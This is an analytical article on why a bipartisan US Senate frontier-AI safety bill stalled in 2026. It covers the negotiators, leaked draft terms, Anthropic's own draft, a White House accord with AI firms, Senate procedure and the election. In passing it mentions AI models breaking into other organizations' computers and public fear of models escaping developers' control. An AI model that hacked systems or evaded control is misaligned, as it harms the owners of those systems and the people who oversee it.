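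A bank that used a high-impact system to approve loans would have sent the Commerce Department a yearly report on the system's design and safety. A utility that let AI run part of the power grid would have had to assess the risks before putting the system into use and every two years afterward. It would also have self-certified that the system met the department's standards, without needing an inspector or outside auditor to agree first. The department could have fined violators up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. It could also have barred a company that broke the rules on purpose from deploying a critical-impact system.

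NIST, the standards agency, would have recommended safeguards to federal agencies for high-impact systems in their fields, without regulating anyone itself. It would also have supported research on tracing the origin of online content and detecting unexpected behavior in AI.

A frontier model offered as a general chatbot was in neither tier unless someone used it for one of the listed decisions. The bill therefore would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was only testing its models and had not deployed them in a bank or a power plant.

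The Commerce Committee, then chaired by Maria Cantwell, approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. That December, Chuck Schumer said he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but Senate Republicans abandoned the effort after winning the election, according to Axios (2024).

Aides say the 2026 draft builds on the old bill, and it does seem to keep some of the structure. Both put the Commerce Department in charge and have companies start by vouching for their own precautions. The reported draft would add government auditors who could check those claims and a power to block a release. It would also shift the focus from decisions about loans and power grids to what the most capable models could do, whoever uses them.

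Neither Republican had seemed likely to support such powers a year earlier. In June 2025, Thune was calling for light regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025). On September 9, Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) reported that Cruz was drafting a bill to waive federal rules for AI companies while they tested and developed products.

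### From confirmation to standstill

In late June 2026, FGS Global (2026), a consultancy, reported that Cruz intended to hold a markup in July. If he meant it for the catastrophic-risk bill, it was delayed.

He publicly confirmed the talks on September 9, in his post on X about biological and nuclear threats. Cantwell raised concerns on X the same day. By September 15, Roll Call had reported that she opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On the Senate floor, she asked for "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people".

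In one of the first press reports, on September 10, Gold wrote that the senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. On September 11, Gold still considered it the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year, but expected "a rocky road ahead". Reuters published the leaked plan to block unsafe models the same day and the plan for government auditors on September 14.

Thune sounded less confident the day after that second leak. He called the bill he was writing with Klobuchar the "right approach" but added, "we'll see if, with everything going on right now … if it gets any traction." John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution close enough to get a vote. Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed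 AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Thune therefore does not seem to have been urging his party to support the draft.

*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that John Kennedy was even more pessimistic on September 16, saying an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session too.

The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz added, "I'm frustrated by that."

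### Warner's request on the Senate floor

Later that day, Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Safety Board bill, which did not yet have a number. He called it "as pared down as possible" and said that if Congress failed on safety, it might never get to jobs, liability or national security. Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for record stock-market listings would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim said the bill could be part of a comprehensive approach, Roll Call reported.

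Cruz objected, which ended the request. He said he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar and shared the concerns about safety. He opposed the authority the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". He also said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

That last criticism of Warner's request was fair, because unanimous consent would have skipped both the committee and the debate. It also applied to Cruz's draft, which he and his partners had shown to companies and advocacy groups but not to the public. Cruz did say he wanted a markup, which would have opened the draft to amendments.

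Warner could hardly have expected his request to succeed. Such requests are useful mainly because they make an opponent object in public and give reasons. Cruz's reply remains his fullest public account of what he wants in a federal law, although he was discussing someone else's bill.

### What senators said and what sources said

The three negotiators have confirmed very little of the draft's content. Most of the detail comes from people who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

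| Subject | Senators on the record | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Thune: "more consequential threats"; Cruz: biological or nuclear threats; Klobuchar: "the greatest risks" | "Catastrophic risks", with biological and nuclear weapons as examples |
| Precautions | No public detail | Companies would have to show they were taking reasonable steps |
| Testing | Klobuchar: developers must work with government experts | The commerce secretary could send auditors |
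| Stopping a model | Cruz, on Warner's bill: a role for "independent judges" | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court |
| State law | Cruz, on Warner's bill: federal standards must address the patchwork | States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks |
| State of the talks | Cruz and Klobuchar on September 29: at a standstill | Close to a proposal, then on hold over disagreements with Anthropic |

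Reuters wrote only that the senators were "debating" the commerce secretary's powers, so at least one of them may have opposed the idea. It cited an aide and a lobbyist on those powers, and an aide and another lobbyist on the limits on state law. At least two lobbyists therefore knew important terms of the bill while its text was not public.

People leak for different reasons. An aide can publicize a clause to make it harder to drop, or to alert opponents in time to remove it. A lobbyist can leak to show clients that they are paying for good information. An office may describe what its own senator wants as if the others had agreed to it. These motives don't make the September reports false, but the final text could differ considerably from them.

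### Drafting outside the committee

Any senator can write a bill with any colleague, and the committee has no formal role until someone introduces it. Staff negotiate the terms, and the Senate's lawyers help put them into legal language. Thune could use Senate Rule XIV to place a bill on the calendar without sending it to committee.

The three senators were a sensible group for these talks. Thune could provide floor time, and Cruz could hold a markup and get a bill through it with Republican votes alone. Klobuchar had worked with Thune on the earlier bill and with Cruz on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In a small group, senators can also test a compromise without having to defend every tentative concession in public.

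The arrangement was much weaker on the Senate floor, where Republicans held 53 seats. Even if all of them voted for cloture, the bill needed seven Democrats, so the negotiators had to find six besides Klobuchar.

Cantwell's absence made that harder. As the committee's ranking member, she led its Democrats, and her staff would normally advise them on a technology bill. Roll Call reported that she was not part of the negotiations "at present" but had given feedback in the past. She therefore had little reason to defend the resulting deal.

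Cantwell's record also made it difficult to win her support for this bargain. In 2025 she called the compromise that Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had reached on state AI laws a "giveaway to tech companies". She objected that it would let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick make states accept its terms or lose federal broadband money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. The 2026 draft would again limit state law and give a commerce secretary new discretion.

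Critics of private drafting can cite the nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that Schumer held in 2023, where technology executives briefed senators. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need for them. Their argument is plausible but hard to prove. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away, and many bills that have public hearings also fail.

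By comparison, the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published a draft first and narrowed its limits on state law after critics attacked those limits. That bill has not passed either, so the episode is better evidence that publishing a draft improves a bill than that it wins votes.

### Anthropic's part in the talks

The public knows more about Anthropic's position than about those of the other companies and advocacy groups that commented on the Senate draft, because Anthropic's proposal leaked.

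On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it would have to go to a judge to do so. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

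Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see its ideas written as a bill. He did not name the offices, so it is unclear whether the three negotiators had the text. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

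Cimino defended the limits on state law partly as a way to win votes, saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not restrain state or federal regulation. He defended the judge's role as a protection against abuse, but accepted that the burden of proof should not be so high that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that a dangerous model has to be taken down before the case is argued in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

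The backlash led the company to say within days, by October 20, that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. Advocates who had seen the text only through a leak got changes that the company had not offered in private.

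Soon afterward, Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. According to Newsquawk, the company objected to an injunction power for the Commerce Department and demanded public disclosures about the risks of its systems. Anthropic's own draft makes the report more believable, because Mowshowitz found it stronger on transparency and weaker on enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, which is consistent with both positions.

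Anthropic's motives can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accuses the company's policy team of putting business interests ahead of safety. The post also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who also thought the shutdown power was too weak but saw a reason for caution, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it. Anthropic had good reason to worry about that after its disputes with the administration that year.

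### What each negotiator could offer

None of the three has publicly listed acceptable concessions, so the possible trades have to be inferred from what they have asked for.

Thune wants rules that address the worst threats without slowing American companies in their competition with China. In return he could offer floor time, which no other senator could promise. The sticking point was whether to use several days of it on a bill that his deputy did not expect to reach a vote and that Trump might veto.

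Cruz wants fewer conflicting state laws, and he wants judges to be able to restrain the Commerce Department. He had apparently already conceded a lot by negotiating over federal audits and a power to block releases, because only a year earlier he had drafted a bill to waive federal rules. His objections to Warner's bill suggest that he would resist giving Commerce much discretion over when to use such powers.

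Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who test their models. She could accept limits on state law for the risks that the federal government would oversee, but she then had to persuade Democrats such as Cantwell that the federal powers were strong enough to justify those limits.

The obvious bargain is federal oversight in exchange for limits on state law, and changing either part affects the value of the other. If the senators had satisfied Anthropic by dropping the injunction power and adding public disclosures, Democrats would have given up state disclosure rules such as California's largely to get federal ones, and the federal government would have had less power to stop a dangerous model. Keeping the injunction power would have made the trade better for Democrats but harder for Cruz to accept, unless a judge had to approve each use.

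That is one plausible explanation of the standstill, but the cause is poorly documented. Cruz blamed a lack of bipartisan agreement but did not say which clause was in dispute. The Punchbowl report reached Newsquawk around October 22, more than three weeks after the talks stalled, and the disagreements it describes could have begun before or after September 29. If they began later, the senators had resumed work and nearly finished. The report's unnamed sources may also have found it convenient to blame a company instead of a colleague.

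### The lame-duck session and Klobuchar's departure

The negotiators' next opportunity was the lame-duck session. Schatz had told reporters on September 29 that the Senate should take up AI then, or return sooner if a catastrophe occurred before the election. By early December, there was no public sign of a markup or an introduced bill. Cruz was already looking ahead to the next Congress and said bipartisan conversations about AI had begun, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

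By then, Democrats who disliked the private draft also had an alternative in the October framework from Cantwell, the senator likely to chair the committee.

The election also gave Democrats a reason to wait. Mowshowitz had warned in October that a lame-duck deal would be the last chance for a Republican Congress to override important state laws in return for weak federal enforcement. Suppose a Democratic senator values the current draft at 60 points and a stronger bill next year at 90. A 50 percent chance of the stronger bill becoming law is worth 45 points, so the senator should take a deal that is certain to pass. Waiting is better if that chance is above two in three. A possible veto lowers the odds for next year, but it also makes a deal this year less certain.

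Klobuchar could not make the same calculation because Minnesota voters elected her governor in November. She is due to take office on January 4, 2027, so any law she helps negotiate as a senator has to pass before then. That gives her a personal reason to settle for less than her party might get by waiting. Her departure also weakens her promises, because she will not be in the Senate to defend a compromise if the House changes it or Trump vetoes it.

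Minnesota's governor appoints someone to fill a vacant Senate seat until a special election, and the appointee will presumably be a Democrat, so the party should not lose a vote on a later bill when Klobuchar leaves. But the new senator will not have her working relationships with Thune and Cruz, or her knowledge of which concessions they have already discussed. Schatz could do part of her work in the talks, since he wrote the CHATBOT Act with Cruz, although he also sponsored the bill that Cruz blocked. Cantwell, as chair, would have the strongest claim to replace her, but Cantwell's terms are stricter.

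Thune and Cruz will remain, but Thune will no longer set the Senate's schedule and Cruz will lose the committee chair. Republicans can still defeat cloture if 41 of their 44 senators refuse to support it. Thune and Cruz could use those votes to demand limits on state law, but they could no longer bring their own draft to a vote.

As governor, Klobuchar may also see the central trade differently. She would decide whether to sign any frontier AI law Minnesota's legislature passed, and a federal bill like the one she was negotiating could stop the state from enforcing it.

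## Why no bill passed before the November 2026 election

The immediate reason was that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a text, and no rival bill had enough support to replace it. Senators have little reason to make painful concessions on a bill they don't expect to become law. By mid-September little time remained, Republicans could not pass a bill alone, the president was hostile and the House speaker preferred self-regulation. Many Democrats also expected better terms after the election.

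### The calendar

On September 11 Reuters reported that the House was due to sit for only one week before the November 3 election and the Senate for three. The Senate can pass an uncontested bill in minutes, but determined opponents can usually delay a bill for as much as two weeks even when they are sure to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* sets out a typical timetable, assuming that the Senate sits eight hours a day on weekdays and opponents use all the time the rules give them. If Thune had brought up a bill on Monday, September 14, it would have gone like this:

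| Step | Day of session | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to take up the bill; supporters file for cloture | 1 | September 14 |
| Cloture vote on that motion | 3 | September 16 |
| Vote to take up the bill; supporters file for cloture again | 6 | September 21 |
| Cloture vote on the bill itself | 8 | September 23 |
| Final vote | 11 | September 28 |

The Senate allows 30 hours of debate after each successful cloture vote, which takes almost four days at eight hours a day. The bill would have used 11 of the Senate's roughly 15 remaining days and then needed time in the House's single week. Cruz also wanted a markup first. By September 29, when he and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, the same timetable would have ended on October 13.

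The Senate can move faster by meeting at night and on weekends, or by agreeing unanimously to vote early. The Congressional Research Service notes that the delay depends partly on how much time the majority leader is willing to spend. The calendar explains well why Congress did not pass a law in response to the September warnings, but it doesn't explain well why the senators had no agreed text by then. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had already been in Cruz's committee for almost a year.

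### Sixty votes

Trump spent part of the summer urging Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster, the use of debate and delay to stop a vote, so they could pass a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Thune kept the 60-vote threshold despite that pressure, according to Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*. It was still in place on December 1, according to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (2026).

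With 53 Republicans in the Senate, a bill needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, plus one more for each Republican who voted no. If Rand Paul and four colleagues had opposed it, it would have needed 12. Budget reconciliation requires only a simple majority, but its rules restrict it to spending and taxes, so a duty to test models or report incidents would have been unlikely to qualify.

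The Senate never voted on the three-senator draft, so nobody knows how many votes it would have won. The 60-vote threshold may have mattered mostly because it forced Republicans to bargain with Democrats over state law. Even a simple majority can be hard to reach. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was part of a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes, and Republicans still failed to unite behind it.

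### Trump and Johnson

In March 2026, the White House wanted Congress to pass an AI bill that year. Asked whether that was the goal, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "Yes, we want to try to get it as expeditiously as possible," according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). But he was talking about the administration's own framework, which required very little of frontier developers.

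Trump was much more hostile to a safety bill. Besides calling the warnings a "hoax" on September 14, he called the issue a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Roll Call reported. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" That was partly true, since hacking is a crime and the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. But no federal law required a frontier developer to test a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

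House Speaker Mike Johnson largely decides which bills the House votes on, so his support mattered nearly as much as the president's. On September 15 he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He argued that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. That argument applies to the Sanders-Casar bill but not to the three-senator draft, which reportedly contained no moratorium. A petition signed by 218 House members can force a vote against a speaker's wishes, but the bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee, and one week was too short for that.

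The president's opposition was probably the biggest obstacle, because it made the others worse. Thune would have had to spend most of his remaining floor time on a bill that Trump might veto. Republicans who voted for it would have defied their own president shortly before an election, perhaps for nothing. Democrats had less reason to give up state laws in exchange for federal duties that might never take effect. Caleb Max, who runs the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told Semafor in June that a framework could pass if Trump endorsed it and "puts a little bit of weight behind it".

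Still, Trump had not threatened to veto a specific text, and Thune and Cruz kept working after his posts. The senators had also failed to settle their differences before he posted.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also called an accord on "super intelligence". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A December AP story names Sam Altman instead, but AP's report on the day of the signing places Brockman at the White House lunch. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended, though neither company signed.

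Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
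3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord covers some subjects that the Senate negotiators were discussing, and its first layer applies during training. But the auditors report to the company's board, not the government. None of the four layers sets a deadline for reporting incidents, gives government testers access, or lets anyone outside the company stop a model.

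The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might be able to use the ban on deceptive practices to sue a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one. It would have a much harder case against a company that hired a lenient auditor.

One can read the accord as preparation for a law. According to Roll Call, it states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Two weeks earlier, Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, had suggested that the industry work out how to regulate itself and that Congress then codify some of the results. Companies that have accepted outside audits in principle will also find it harder to call such audits unworkable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw a path toward a self-regulatory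 standard and considered the accord a largely positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

In the short run, the industry's safety commitments mostly replaced legislation. After the White House meeting, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The same day, he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, AP (2026) reported. Duball likewise concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

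Everett and Gold reported the standstill in the Senate early that morning, before the White House published the text of the accord, so the accord did not cause it. But Johnson had announced on September 15 that he and Trump were summoning the executives, and the prospect of a voluntary deal could have made some Republicans less eager for a law.

### Reasons to wait

In June, Semafor reported that "a broad swath of Democrats" preferred to wait until after the election, when they might get more credit for the final bill. They had little to lose by waiting, because California's frontier law was already in force and New York's was due to take effect in January. A federal bill that overrode such laws could have left Democrats with weaker rules than passing no bill at all. Representative Ted Lieu told reporters that states would have to act until Congress could.

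Some Democrats were not waiting for the election to pass. Lori Trahan argued in June that delay would let "a couple of powerful private companies" set the rules, and Klobuchar was still negotiating in September. Warner's request for unanimous consent on September 29 had little chance of succeeding, but it suggests that he was open to a law before the election.

Hawley and other Republicans hostile to the technology companies did not want to give those companies anything that looked like a win, so they resisted limits on state law more than they resisted regulation. In a September 29 op-ed, Hawley called for mandatory national security tests before release, which was more than most of his party would accept. A bill that limited state law to give companies a single national rule could therefore lose his wing of the party, and a bill without that rule could lose Cruz.

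Cruz seemed to want a deal before the election, but many of his Republican colleagues saw less reason to hurry. If Democrats won a majority, Republicans would have a weaker bargaining position in January, but Trump could still veto a stricter bill. Passing a bill quickly would have meant quarreling with him.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the election through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. CNBC counted the spending in federal filings up to October 20, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*:

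| Groups | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network, which favors faster development and uniform national rules | About $26 million | About $8 million |
| Groups that favor stronger safeguards and more power for states | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

CNBC's total was about $78.5 million, so roughly $5.5 million falls outside these four figures. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* points out that counts based on these filings exclude contributions from nonprofit groups that can keep their donors secret.

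The groups for stronger safeguards spent more, partly with Anthropic's money, so these numbers don't fit well with the claim that industry money blocked regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted Congress to override differing state laws, so it was not against federal legislation as such.

The money could still have frightened individual members. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who wrote a state AI safety bill and ran for Congress. He lost the June primary by 39 percent to 35. But an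 Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, so his loss is poor evidence that opponents of regulation can decide an election by spending money.

The networks also avoided many of the races where they might have changed the result. Only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Some of the advertisements were not about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

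Campaign money therefore seems to explain little about the Senate talks. None of the three negotiators was running for the Senate in 2026, although Klobuchar was running for governor. Direct lobbying over the text probably mattered more. The election results may make members less afraid of the super PACs next time. Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, lost even though two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Candidates backed by the other side had mixed results too.

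### Why public alarm was not enough

Voters were worried about AI, and politicians should care most about voters' worries during an election. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". In CNBC's survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed relevant rules, while 32 percent wanted development to continue. The November exit poll on AI and data centers also showed widespread concern.

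These numbers are large, but they don't show support for any one bill. A person can think AI is developing too fast because of its effect on jobs or electricity costs. The CNBC question comes closest to asking about legislation, and the pause that most voters chose is far stricter than anything in the reported Senate draft. A senator who read the poll might have concluded that a narrow bill would please few of those voters.

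The alarm led to more proposals. Within weeks of Amodei's essay, Kennedy and Warner had each tried to pass a bill on the Senate floor and Sanders had introduced one. But there was no more agreement on any one bill, and the alarm came only seven weeks before the election. It may also have made a deal harder to reach, since a bill about biological and nuclear weapons looked less adequate once the public was worried about models escaping their developers' control.

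### When Congress has moved quickly

Congress has passed major laws in less time than it had left in September 2026. A few days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House rejected the bill on September 29, and stock prices fell sharply. The Senate passed a revised version on October 1, the House accepted it on October 3, and President George W. Bush signed it that day, a month before an election. In March 2020, Senate Democrats twice blocked a coronavirus relief bill, but the Senate passed a revised version 96 to 0 on March 25, and President Trump signed it two days later.

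Both cases show that neither the calendar nor the 60-vote rule stops a bill that leaders want badly enough. In both, the damage was already happening, so members could see the harm from each day's delay, and the president was asking for the bill. In 2026, by contrast, AI models had broken into other organizations' computers, but nobody had reported deaths, and Trump was telling the public that the danger was invented. Spending was also easier to agree on, because members could settle disputes by changing the amounts. There is no obvious compromise between letting the commerce secretary block a model and requiring a judge to approve the block, although a short emergency order followed by court review comes close.

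The 2024 election is a closer comparison, since Senate Republicans dropped that year's AI talks after winning control of the chamber. Axios reported that Cruz had already objected to adding several AI measures to must-pass legislation, including Cantwell and Young's bill on voluntary testing. He saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. In both years, the party that expected to gain power had a reason not to settle before the election. Republicans had a stronger reason in 2024 because they were about to hold the White House as well, while Democrats who waited in 2026 will still have to deal with Trump's veto.

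### The last weeks of the old Congress

The lame-duck session gave the negotiators a little more time, but other legislation competed for it. On November 18 the Senate had three weeks of work scheduled before the holidays, and Republicans were debating whether to use some of that time on a $350 billion defense package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Government funding was due to run out on December 11. Under the Congressional Research Service's timetable, a contested AI bill that came up on Monday, December 7 would not get a final Senate vote until December 21.

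Sponsors can avoid most of that delay by adding their text to the annual defense bill. In late November, supporters of tighter limits on AI chip sales to China were trying to add theirs. They had several numbered bills to draw on, and both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. The three-senator draft had no public text and no known support from Johnson. Adding it to the defense bill could have solved its shortage of floor time but would not have settled the disagreement among the three senators.

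### What the election changed

Democrats gained a net nine Senate seats, according to Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026). If every member of the majority supports a bill and all 100 senators vote, the arithmetic in the Senate changes as follows:

| | Republican majority of 53 | Democratic majority of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed from the other party for cloture | 7 | 4 |
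| Votes needed from the other party to override a veto | 14 | 11 |

Democrats might also change the filibuster rule. After his reelection as leader, Schumer said his caucus's talks about it "will begin very soon", according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*. If they ended the filibuster, Democrats could pass an AI bill without any Republican votes, but they would still need 11 Republican senators to override a veto. The change would therefore matter only if Trump accepted a bill that fewer than four Republican senators supported, which seems unlikely.

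Four Republicans could plausibly support a bill on advanced AI. Thune, Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Todd Young have each sponsored or negotiated one, and all five will still be in the Senate. But it is hard to write a text that four of them and nearly every Democrat would support. Young's bill relies on voluntary tests and Hawley's on compulsory ones, Kennedy wants companies to control the kill switch, and Cruz wants to limit state law. Cruz has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, but he has not said which of his conditions he would drop.

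Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to bring the Senate's AI work together, according to WFTV. Such a committee could negotiate trades between subjects now handled by different committees. But the Senate would first have to create it, choose its members and decide whether it could send bills to the floor, while Cantwell's committee could start on her framework in January. Cruz said the plan "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Sanders did not immediately endorse it. Schumer, who has not taken a public position on the plan, defeated Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers and might have supported Hickenlooper's proposal.

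The election may also increase pressure from the states. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments. If some of those states pass frontier laws in 2027, companies will want a national rule more than they do now, and Democrats would give up more state protections by agreeing to one.

Trump remains the largest uncertainty. In early November Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. On December 1 he said he and the Democrats both wanted to make deals, and mentioned health care, according to WPXI's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader*. He might accept a law requiring the outside audits that the companies promised in September, since he signed the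 document containing that promise. A power to block a model's release would be much harder to reconcile with what he has said.
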